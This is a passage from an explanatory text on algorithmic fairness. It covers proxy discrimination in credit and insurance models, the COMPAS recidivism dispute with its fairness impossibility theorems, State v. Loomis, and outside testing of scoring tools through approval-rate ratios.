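The same feature can pass this test for one attribute and fail it for another. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher prices for members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. It would probably stop predicting claims if the model included genetic risk, but not if it included race. The insurer is therefore using membership as a proxy for genes rather than race, even though the higher prices affect Black customers more.

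Prince and Schwarcz argue that if the law bars a model from using an attribute, and the information it carries isn't available more directly, a model with enough data is virtually certain to find proxies. How to prevent this depends on why the attribute predicts the outcome. Sex predicts car-insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have had no good measure of care. A model without data on sex may instead use something like shopping at a men's clothing store, an example from Prince's *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Devices that record sudden braking could make both sex and the clothing store unnecessary. Similarly, if a job requires height, the employer can give the model the applicants' heights. But no other data can replace the gene for Huntington's disease, because the gene causes the disease. A model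 barred from using genetic tests will use family history or visits to a support group's website.

This argument is convincing for genes. For race and lending, it depends on whether race still predicts default once the lender has good information on income, savings and job security, which varies from one dataset to another. If it does not, a proxy for race would not improve the predictions of a model that has this information.

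### Looking for proxies inside the model

Computer scientists have a different definition. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look for a step inside the model whose result is closely associated with the protected attribute and also influences the final decision. They measure the association between the result of a step, X, and the attribute, Z, by

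1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X,Z)

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X when Z is known, H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about Z when X is known, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure is 1 if X and Z determine each other and 0 if they are unrelated. Influence is how often the decision changes when the step's result for one person is replaced with the result for another person chosen at random.

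The measure requires the step to predict the group and the group to predict the step. Datta and colleagues chose this because almost any large set of features, taken together, reveals a person's race. If that alone counted as using a proxy, most models would fail. Suppose a bank lends in one mostly white postcode and one mostly Black postcode, and refuses applicants from another mostly white postcode and another mostly Black one. Its data reveal race, but its decisions don't use that information.

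In both Alder and Birch, the association between postcode and group is about 0.36, and the influence of postcode is 0.5. Datta and colleagues' method would therefore flag both cities or neither, whereas Prince and Schwarcz's test flags only Alder. The Datta method finds where group information enters a decision, but it doesn't test whether the feature would have been useful without that information.

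Examining a program's internal steps can reveal discrimination that doesn't show up in approval rates. Suppose that postcode identifies race perfectly, and that half of the people in each group want a loan. A bank's program offers loans to the white people who want one and to the Black people who don't. Half of each group gets an offer, so comparing offer rates by race shows no difference. But Datta and colleagues' method would find the step in the program that separates white from Black postcodes.

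Datta and colleagues' method requires access to the program itself. They proved that no definition of proxy use based only on how outputs depend on inputs can satisfy four conditions they consider natural, so their definition also depends on how the program is written. As a result, the method can find a proxy in one program but not in another that makes the same decision about everyone. They also concede that their search can miss a proxy made up of many different steps that each have little influence. A large neural network might well contain a proxy in this form.

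Even a confirmed proxy may be lawful. Datta and colleagues leave people to judge whether it is, and note that American law does not treat a hairstyle as a proxy for race, however closely the two are linked, because people choose their hairstyles. The French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), likewise distinguishes a disparity, which is only a difference in results, from discrimination, which requires a judgment about values and context.

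### Income

Most real features lie somewhere between Alder and Birch. Income is a good example, since people with less money miss payments more often whatever their race or sex, but income also differs between groups. Suppose the records look like this:

| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 70 people, 5% default | 30 people, 10% default |
| Blues | 30 people, 10% default | 70 people, 15% default |
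| Prediction without group | 6.5% | 13.5% |

Within each group, a low income adds five percentage points to the risk of default. The model that is not given the group adds seven. The extra two points arise because most people with low incomes are Blues, who default more often at every level of income. The model therefore raises a low-income Green's predicted risk partly because he resembles Blues, and it predicts 13.5 percent when low-income Greens default at 10 percent.

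Prince and Schwarcz's definition counts a feature as a proxy if its usefulness comes even "in part" from its link to the attribute. Income would therefore be a proxy here, though five of the seven points have nothing to do with group. Deleting income would lose those five points too, and the model might then rely more on postcode. The association between income and group is only about 0.06 on Datta and colleagues' measure, so a threshold low enough to catch income would also catch many features that nobody objects to.

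Bank examiners have used a looser standard. Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, quote an FDIC warning about a factor "so highly correlated with a prohibited basis that it serves as a proxy". This standard doesn't account for why the factor predicts default or set a limit on the correlation. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law article, suggests that lawmakers develop caps on permissible proxy power as courts and builders learn more about particular features. A cap based only on correlation would treat the postcodes of Alder and Birch alike.

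Sandy and colleagues note that how often a person changes address may predict credit risk without any clear business reason, and may also act as a proxy for race or ethnicity. Ruth lost ten points on a similar feature because she had lived at her address for only a year. To learn whether those points reflected her reliability or her resemblance to some group, the bank would have to refit the scorecard with race included, but American law generally stops lenders from collecting applicants' race except for mortgages.

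### What more powerful models change

A model that can combine features freely should infer race better than a scorecard can. It also finds other patterns better, so a wider gap between groups after a lender switches to such a model does not prove that the model is inferring race.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, used data on US mortgages to compare the default predictions of traditional statistical models with those of machine learning. They tried to separate two possible causes of unequal effects. One is what they call triangulation, in which the model reconstructs an excluded attribute such as race from other features. The other is flexibility, the ability to fit more complicated relationships between features and default.

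A more flexible model can hurt a group even if it has no data on who belongs to that group. Suppose the risk of default hardly changes with income above $2,000 a month but rises sharply below it. A model that assumes risk changes steadily with income will underestimate the risk of the poorest applicants and overestimate that of people just above $2,000. A flexible model corrects both errors. If there are two groups, Blues and Greens, and more Blues than Greens earn less than $2,000, Blues lose more from the correction, even if Blues and Greens with the same income default equally often.

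Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In their simple model of the mortgage market, it increased differences in interest rates both between groups and within them. They attributed these changes primarily to flexibility and less to triangulation, so hiding race from the model more effectively would have prevented only a small share of the increase. Lenders may still be at fault, because a more accurate prediction can rest on differences that past discrimination produced. The interest rates also come from a simulation, and real lenders might pass on the gains in accuracy differently.

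*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, July 2026) found a similar pattern at a digital lender in Southern Europe. Alcarva fitted several models to 20,000 loan applications without giving the models the sensitive attributes. He measured the disparate-impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by everyone else's. He measured accuracy as Blattner and Nelson did, by how often a model ranks a defaulter as the riskier of two people.

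| Model | Accuracy | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.4% | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 79.2% | 0.58 |

With the logistic regression, the disadvantaged group got 67 approvals for every 100 it would have had if approved at the same rate as everyone else. With the network, it got 58. Most of the shortfall was already present in the simple, readable model. The network was considerably more accurate, but it increased the shortfall by nine points.

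Alcarva's disadvantaged group combines ethnic and economic disadvantage, so the ratios can't show whether the models penalized ethnicity, poverty or both. Unlike the analysis by Fuster and colleagues, they also don't separate triangulation from flexibility. They are good evidence that deleting sensitive attributes did not produce equal approval rates at this lender, but much weaker evidence that the network inferred applicants' group membership.

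Alcarva also tried to close the gap. Reweighing the records raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Another method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's output, and penalizes the first model when the guesses are right. It gave a ratio of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76.5 percent, still higher than that of the plain logistic regression. Alcarva concludes that fairness reduces accuracy less than people assume. Results from one lender can't establish that in general, but they do mean that a lender should measure the loss of accuracy before citing it as an excuse for leaving the gap in place. Both methods need to know people's groups during fitting, so a lender that had deleted this information everywhere could not have used them.

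### Letting the model see the attribute

Some economists therefore argue that a builder should give the model the protected attribute in order to correct for it. Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a way to do this in 2011. The builder first fits the model with the attribute included, so that the other features no longer stand in for it. When scoring people, the builder then uses the attribute's average value for everyone instead of each person's actual group.

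With the income records above, the first step finds that a low income adds five percentage points and being Blue adds another five. The second step treats everyone as half Green and half Blue, so the predictions are 7.5 percent for high incomes and 12.5 percent for low ones. If the bank's limit is 13 percent, it now accepts the people with low incomes, whom it would have refused when their prediction was 13.5 percent. In Alder the method gives everyone 15 percent, because postcode has no effect of its own. In Birch it changes nothing. Prince and Schwarcz list this kind of model among the potentially effective remedies for proxy discrimination.

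The correction makes the bank's predictions less accurate. People with low incomes default at a rate of 13.5 percent, but the bank now treats them as if the rate were 12.5 percent. The method also doesn't remove any difference that comes from features that are predictive in their own right, so Birch's Blues get no more loans than before.

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues went further in "Algorithmic Fairness" (2018). They argued that an institution that wants more equal results should still predict as accurately as it can, with race included, and then choose a different cut-off for each group. In a college admissions example, they showed that including race could improve both the quality and the diversity of the admitted class.

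A model that isn't given a protected trait can still disadvantage a group because the same fact can predict different outcomes in different groups. Suppose 100 applicants have never had a loan. Of these, 75 grew up in the bank's home country, and 20 percent of them default, since many have no loans because lenders turned them down. The other 25 are recent immigrants who have no loans because they have just arrived, and 8 percent of them default. A model without national origin predicts a 17 percent default risk for all 100. If the bank's limit is 10 percent, it refuses the immigrants, whom it would have accepted had the model used national origin. The same can happen in insurance. If young women drive more carefully than young men, but the insurer may not use sex or measure care, the women pay part of the cost of the men's accidents through their premiums.

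But in Alder, a bank that knows each applicant's group and makes no correction approves 100 Greens and no Blues, which is worse for the Blues than if the bank didn't know. The case for including race therefore depends on the bank making the correction. Bill Fair's 1978 testimony likewise combined unrestricted prediction with a target set by Congress, and a lender would have good reason to accept the first and resist the second.

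Separate cut-offs also raise Feldman's complaint about Household's scorecard again, but in the other direction. A lender might refuse a Green with a risk of 16 percent and lend to a Blue with a risk of 18 percent, purely because of their groups. People who believe that nobody should gain or lose by race will object to this even if it makes up for past injustice. But *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* reports that critics of fairness through unawareness compare it to color-blindness, which they regard as a racist ideology.

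American law makes either method risky for lenders. Credit rules bar the use of race in scoring, and separate cut-offs by race are disparate treatment almost by definition. Pope and Sydnor's method is easier to defend, because two people with the same answers always get the same score, but the builder has still used race to set the weights. Cofone (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes a paradox in which an institution must ignore the protected attribute to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina has made Kleinberg and colleagues' example harder to put into practice.

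Prince and Schwarcz also consider a remedy that does not require giving the model race. The law could list the features that lenders may use and forbid all others, rather than ban only certain features. That would stop a model from using shopping habits and film tastes as proxies for a protected attribute. It would do less about income, which would surely be on the list, because two of the seven points for income would still come from group membership.

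## The COMPAS dispute over predicting reoffending

American courts and corrections departments use a scoring tool called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to estimate who will commit another crime. In May 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants, although it does not receive anyone's race. The tool's maker, Northpointe (now equivant), denied this. Both sides used the same records and calculated correctly, but they measured different things. Within months, researchers proved that a tool can rarely do well on both measures.

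### What goes into a COMPAS score

Northpointe built COMPAS to help corrections staff decide how to supervise and treat offenders. According to *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on the tool's use in sentencing, a COMPAS report has two parts. One covers a person's needs, such as housing or drug treatment. The other gives three risk scores from 1 to 10, for misconduct before trial, any new crime and violent crime. A score is a rank within a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

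Staff fill in a 137-question form from an interview and the person's criminal file. The questions range from the number of earlier arrests to how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Northpointe has described the general form of the calculation, and *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reproduces its formula for the violence score. The score is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales, which summarize answers about past violence, about work and education, and about failures to comply with supervision. Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret and doesn't explain how it turns answers into a subscale. If Northpointe's description is accurate, COMPAS is closer to Ruth's scorecard than to a neural network, and is opaque because it is secret rather than because it is complex.

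Critics often call COMPAS a model with 137 features. According to equivant's 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk score has only six inputs, and most of the questions concern needs. Much of this disagreement is about how to count inputs. By Rudin and colleagues' list, the score for the risk of any new crime uses two ages and three subscales, but those subscales summarize 26 answers, and a mistake in any of them could change the score.

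### ProPublica's count of the mistakes

Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people whom the Broward County sheriff's office had scored in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to the county's criminal records. In a random sample of 400 matches, about 4 percent were wrong. The reporters counted a person as a recidivist if police arrested them for a new offense within two years. They left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date. The two-year period came from Northpointe's user guide.

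Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated everything above low as "higher risk" and compared the labels with what happened to 7,214 people. Of these, 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
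| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |

Among the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had marked 805 as higher risk, a false positive rate of 45 percent. For white defendants the rate was 23 percent. Among defendants who were rearrested, COMPAS had marked 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk, which are the false negative rates. COMPAS therefore tended to err against Black defendants and in favor of white ones, although it was right about equally often for both.

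### The replies from Northpointe and from criminologists

William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan replied for Northpointe in July 2016. They objected that ProPublica had compared the wrong percentages and should have started from the people who received a given label. Among defendants marked as higher risk, 63 percent of the 2,174 Black defendants and 59 percent of the 854 white defendants were rearrested. This share is called the positive predictive value. A judge looking at a score doesn't yet know whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs to know how often people with that score do. By this measure the label was about equally accurate for both groups, and if anything slightly more accurate for Black defendants.

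A second reply came from three researchers who said they were not endorsing COMPAS. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalyzed 5,278 of the Broward defendants and found these rearrest rates:

| COMPAS label | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

COMPAS also ranked rearrested people above the others about equally often in both groups, 69 percent of the time for white defendants and 70 percent for Black defendants. Once the researchers accounted for score, age and sex, race no longer made a statistically significant improvement to their predictions of rearrest. Anne Cleary had proposed this test for exams in the 1960s, and Flores and colleagues criticized the reporters for ignoring the professional standards that grew out of such work. But the same literature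 also produced Nancy Cole's rival criterion, which requires selecting potential successes at the same rate in each group. Applied to defendants who are not rearrested, it requires equal false positive rates, which ProPublica had checked.

Some of Flores and colleagues' other complaints were weaker. They pointed out that Northpointe designed the recidivism scores for people on probation, while ProPublica's sample was people awaiting trial. That is a fair criticism of Broward County for using the scores before trial, but it doesn't excuse how the scores performed there. They also objected to ProPublica's grouping of medium scores with high ones. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the gap widened, and Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

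### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap in mistakes followed from the property Northpointe was defending. The argument needs only four quantities for each group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people marked high risk who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders marked low risk.
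- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who don't reoffend but are marked high risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool marks (1 − FNR) × pN of them as high risk. If these correct marks make up a share PPV of all the high-risk marks, there must be (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong marks for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong marks by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

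FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This holds for any tool and any group, because it follows from the counts by algebra alone. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the tool marks 325 of them as likely to reoffend. If 60 percent of the people it marks reoffend, it must also mark about 217 of the 500 who don't, or 43 percent. In the second group, it marks 260 of the 400 people who reoffend, so it must also mark about 173 of the 600 who don't, or 29 percent.

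The builder can close this gap in false positive rates only by creating a gap in either the share of reoffenders missed or the PPV. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 29 percent with the same PPV, the tool would have to miss 57 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 35 percent. If it still missed 35 percent, the PPV in that group would have to rise to 69 percent. A high-risk mark would then mean a 69 percent chance of reoffending in the first group and 60 percent in the other, and a judge who knew this would have reason to treat the same mark differently depending on the defendant's group.

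In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups as it had for white defendants, the higher reoffending rate alone would have raised the false positive rate for Black defendants to 38 percent, compared with 23 percent for white defendants. The actual rate for Black defendants was 45 percent, and most of the additional seven points arose because COMPAS flagged 72 percent of Black reoffenders but 52 percent of white ones. Chouldechova found gaps in the error rates at every cut-off she tried, so Northpointe could not have eliminated them by moving the cut-off between low and medium risk.

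In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about scores rather than marks. No method can meet three conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. The first is that scores are calibrated in each group, in the strict sense that 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The second is that the average score of people who reoffend is the same in both groups, and the third is that the average score of people who don't reoffend is also the same.

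The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of the people who reoffend and y the average score of those who don't, and suppose both are the same in each group. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

This rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, when the tool gives every reoffender a score of 1 and everybody else a score of 0.

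Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can approximately meet the conditions only when one of the two exceptions approximately holds. The theorem applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's, because the proof does not depend on how the scores were produced. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but do not guarantee it. They give the example of a tool that assigns everyone the same score, which would meet all three conditions when base rates are equal but would be useless to a court.

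### A mistake in the shared data

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein reported an error in the files that both sides had used. The criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so they did not cover two full years for anyone scored after April 1, 2014. The reporters correctly dropped people scored after that date who had not been rearrested, but they kept those who had. This raised the share of people rearrested from about 36 to 45 percent.

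The error hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated within one group, either people who were rearrested or people who were not. The positive predictive value (PPV) combines the two groups, so the published figure was too high. With a base rate of 36 percent, the identity above gives a PPV of about 52 percent for all defendants, rather than the published 61. The rearrest rates from Flores and colleagues are too high for the same reason. A person marked as higher risk in Broward County was therefore only slightly more likely than not to be arrested again within two years. The county's files also missed arrests elsewhere, so the true figure would be higher by an unknown amount.

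By then the data had become a standard test for fairness methods. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, criticizes the habit of using the Broward file to show that a new method performs well without accounting for how criminal justice works. A method that closes the gap in this file has done so only for arrests recorded in one county, in data that include too many of the people who were arrested.

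### Whether unequal mistakes are discrimination

The theorems do not determine which measure a court should prefer. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that gaps in error rates are poor evidence of discrimination, because they can arise even when a court applies the same standard to everyone.

Suppose a court knows every defendant's true risk of committing a violent crime and jails everyone above 25 percent. Of 200 Greens, 150 have a risk of 10 percent and 50 have a risk of 40 percent. Of 200 Blues, 50 have a risk of 10 percent and 150 have a risk of 40 percent. The court jails 50 Greens, including 30 of the 165 who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 18 percent. It jails 150 Blues, including 90 of the 135 who would not have reoffended, a rate of 67 percent. Yet the court treats Blues and Greens with the same risk identically.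 The gap in false positive rates depends on how many people in each group are far above or below the threshold, whereas discrimination in the usual sense concerns whether both groups face the same threshold.

Rudin and colleagues found a real case of this. A model that uses only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, because young people reoffend more and the Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger.

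Corbett-Davies and Goel set the threshold for detention by weighing the harm of detaining people against the harm of the crimes it prevents. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the court should detain anyone whose risk is at least 25 percent. They calculate that equalizing false positive rates in Broward County with the least overall harm would require thresholds of 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (They print the two numbers the wrong way round, as their own discussion of the effects makes clear.) The court would then detain white defendants with a risk of 20 percent but release Black defendants with a risk of 30 percent. If most victims of those released were also Black, the policy would hurt people in both groups.

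Equal false positive rates can also hide harm. If prosecutors began charging many more Black people with minor drug offenses, and courts released them because they were unlikely to be violent, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall. The same number of people would be wrongly jailed, but that number would be divided by a larger total of harmless defendants, because the total would include people who should never have been in court.

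This argument also damages Northpointe's defense. Scores based only on postcode are calibrated in a city like Birch, where both groups default equally often within each postcode. But a bank that ignores incomes and payment records can use those scores to refuse nearly all of its creditworthy Blue applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore want institutions to use all the information that improves the prediction, including protected attributes. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 were rearrested about as often as men with a score of 5, so a judge who treats women and men with the same score alike is too hard on women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

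Critics of error rates argue convincingly that a court can't conclude anyone applied a harsher standard just because the false positive rate was 45 percent for one group and 23 percent for another. But their argument depends on the risk estimates being right, and these were estimates of arrest. The gap between arrest and offending can vary by neighborhood and race, and no calibration test would reveal it. The argument also depends on a day in jail harming everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a different risk threshold for Black defendants might be justified if detaining them did more social damage.

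The error rates also measure how the harm from mistakes is divided between groups, which the defenders' figures leave out. Chouldechova proved that when a high-risk mark brings a harsher penalty, the difference between two groups' average penalties is the difference in their error rates multiplied by the extra penalty. If Broward County had jailed everyone marked as higher risk for 60 days and released the rest, Black defendants who would not have been rearrested would have spent on average 13 more days in jail than white defendants who would not have been. This is a reason against using the scores that way, even if nobody intended the disparity or misjudged any individual's risk. If a high-risk mark brought help with housing or addiction instead of jail, the same difference in error rates would benefit Black defendants more.

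### What secrecy prevented people from checking

ProPublica also ran a regression on who got a medium or high score. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later arrests, it found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get such a score. Rudin and colleagues doubted this result because they doubted the company's account of how age enters the score.

Age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that lower a COMPAS score. At any given age, the lowest possible score should therefore belong to people just arrested for the first time who have no other risk factors. If the formula were a plain weighted sum, as documented, these lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age. In the Broward data they form a curve that flattens with age. The lowest raw violence score, before conversion to a rank from 1 to 10, falls by about 0.2 points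 per year up to age 22, by 0.07 until about 35, and by 0.025 after 48.

An analyst who assumes a steady effect of age will misjudge the youngest people, and if more of them are Black, some of the effect of age will look like an effect of race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted the curved effect of age from COMPAS scores and tried to predict the remainder, adding race improved the predictions very little. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. Their claim that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age is not quite right, because its published regression sorted people into three age bands. But their criticism still partly holds, because a single band for everyone under 25 also misses the steep drop in scores at those ages.

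Their own reconstruction is uncertain too. It included none of the 22 answers about work, education and drug use, and criminal history explained surprisingly little of the rest of the score. COMPAS may rely heavily on questions about jobs and money, which would worry many people more than a reliance on past arrests. The records may also have contained mistakes. Only the company could settle the matter, and it could do so quickly by publishing the weights.

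Mistakes in the answers are a more immediate problem for a defendant. If clerks get 1 percent of answers wrong, about three in four forms of 137 questions will contain at least one error, and nearly one in four will have an error among the 26 answers used for the general score. Rudin and colleagues found people in the Broward data who had long records and the lowest possible score, 1, including a man with convictions or charges for trafficking cocaine and for battering a pregnant woman. They could not tell whether somebody had mistyped his history or the formula had produced that score from correct data.

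A New York prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, found a wrong answer on his own form, but only after the parole board had turned him down. He could show that the answer was wrong, but without the weights he could not show that it had changed his score, so the discovery did not help him. Publishing the weights does not prevent typing errors. In California, a clerk entered a defendant's history incorrectly into a simple, public scoring tool, and the man killed a bystander after his release. But with a public tool, anyone who has the correct history can work out the correct score.

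### How little a simple model loses

COMPAS predicted rearrest no better than a much simpler model, so its accuracy might not justify its secrecy. In January 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, of Dartmouth College, published a comparison of COMPAS with a logistic regression that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. On the Broward data, the regression was right about 67 percent of the time and COMPAS about 65 percent. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right 55 percent of the time. Dressel and Farid also recruited people online, who did about as well as COMPAS after reading a short description of each defendant.

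The company replied that the researchers had misdescribed the risk model and had not tested their own model on an independent sample. The second objection is reasonable, since a model can predict well in the county where it was fitted and worse elsewhere. However, a concurring opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court had already cited a 2014 study of parolees in which a model with four features (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) did as well as COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues list several more such results, some with rules short enough for a judge to memorize. The Broward result is therefore not peculiar to one dataset, but it doesn't show whether the needs part of COMPAS, which no simple model replaces, is useful for planning treatment.

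### State v. Loomis

Seven weeks after the ProPublica story, a court ruled on whether judges may use such a score. Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The trial judge cited the scores together with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, ruled out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

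Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, the score described a group rather than him, and the tool took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it said Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the report, and that the judge had seen nothing Loomis had not. But as the case of Rodríguez illustrates, checking the answers is of limited use to someone who can't show how those answers affected the score.

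The court held on the second argument that a score may contribute to an individual sentence as long as it is one factor among several. On the third, it found that using sex makes the predictions more accurate and so benefits defendants too. Loomis's side believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. The court did not decide whether using sex violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because Loomis had not argued that it did.

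The Wisconsin Supreme Court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required every report with a COMPAS score to carry warnings, including that the company keeps the weights secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

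The limits are hard to apply. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but not when deciding whether to lock him up. For someone like Loomis, these were nearly the same decision. The warning about race also gives judges no guidance on what to do. The rearrest rates from Flores and colleagues give no reason to discount a Black defendant's score of 8. The false positive rates might seem to give one, but the warning includes neither set of figures.

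Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court had refused it without explanation. Loomis lost mainly because the sentencing judge said he would have given the same sentence without the score, so the case is a weak test of what happens when a score does change a sentence.

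### Tools compared with judges

Defenders of risk scoring have long asked what would replace it. Flores and colleagues cite reviews of research going back to 1954 and say it is settled that statistical tools predict reoffending better than unaided professional judgment. Dressel and Farid's volunteers, whose results seem to contradict this, had an easier task than judges do. They read a short summary of the relevant facts and learned after each guess whether it was right, while judges have crowded files and seldom learn how their decisions turned out.

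The most detailed comparison of judges with a model is "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and three colleagues. They studied about 758,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to miss court, so the researchers trained a model made of decision trees to predict that. Jailed defendants had no chance to miss court, so the researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones to account for the missing outcomes. Judges released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. In simulations, following the model's ranking could have cut failures to appear by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42 percent without more failures to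 appear. The model could have achieved these reductions while also jailing fewer Black and Hispanic defendants.

These are estimates of what a court could achieve if it followed the model. In practice, a judge sees the score and may ignore it. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk tool. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that this produced only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

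In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported a better test from Dane County, Wisconsin. A trial there randomized whether the judge saw a defendant's results from the Public Safety Assessment, a scorecard whose point values are public. Seeing the results did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the tool's recommendations would have made the decisions worse.

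The New York and Dane County results are not direct opposites, because the two studies tested different kinds of tool and judged success differently. The New York model was large and fitted to local records, while Dane County used a short scorecard built for the whole country. Greater accuracy may mean giving up some readability, since the New York model looked more accurate but nobody could work out its predictions by hand. But that model has beaten judges only in a simulation, and the scorecard did not improve on the sitting judge when it was tried in a real courtroom.

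## Testing a tool from outside by comparing outcomes and changing inputs

ProPublica tested COMPAS using scores and arrest records, without seeing the tool's weights. Most people who test a scoring tool from outside have no more information than that. They can compare outcomes between groups or, if the tool accepts made-up applications, change one detail and see whether the decision changes.

### Comparing approval rates

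Suppose 900 people apply to Ruth's bank in a year:

| | Applied | Approved | Approval rate | Ratio to the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 300 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 180 | 45% | 0.75 |

The best-known standard for judging the figures in the last column is the four-fifths rule from US employment law. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). If the rule applied to lending, the bank would have to approve 12 more women to pass.

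The agencies call this a rule of thumb, and it can give odd results. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 American lenders refused 16.6 percent of Black applicants and 5.8 percent of white applicants for ordinary home-purchase loans. If the lenders approved everyone else, the ratio of approval rates is 0.89, which passes easily, although they refused Black applicants almost three times as often. An employer who hires 2 percent of the men who apply and 1.5 percent of the women fails, even though the rates differ by only one applicant in 200.

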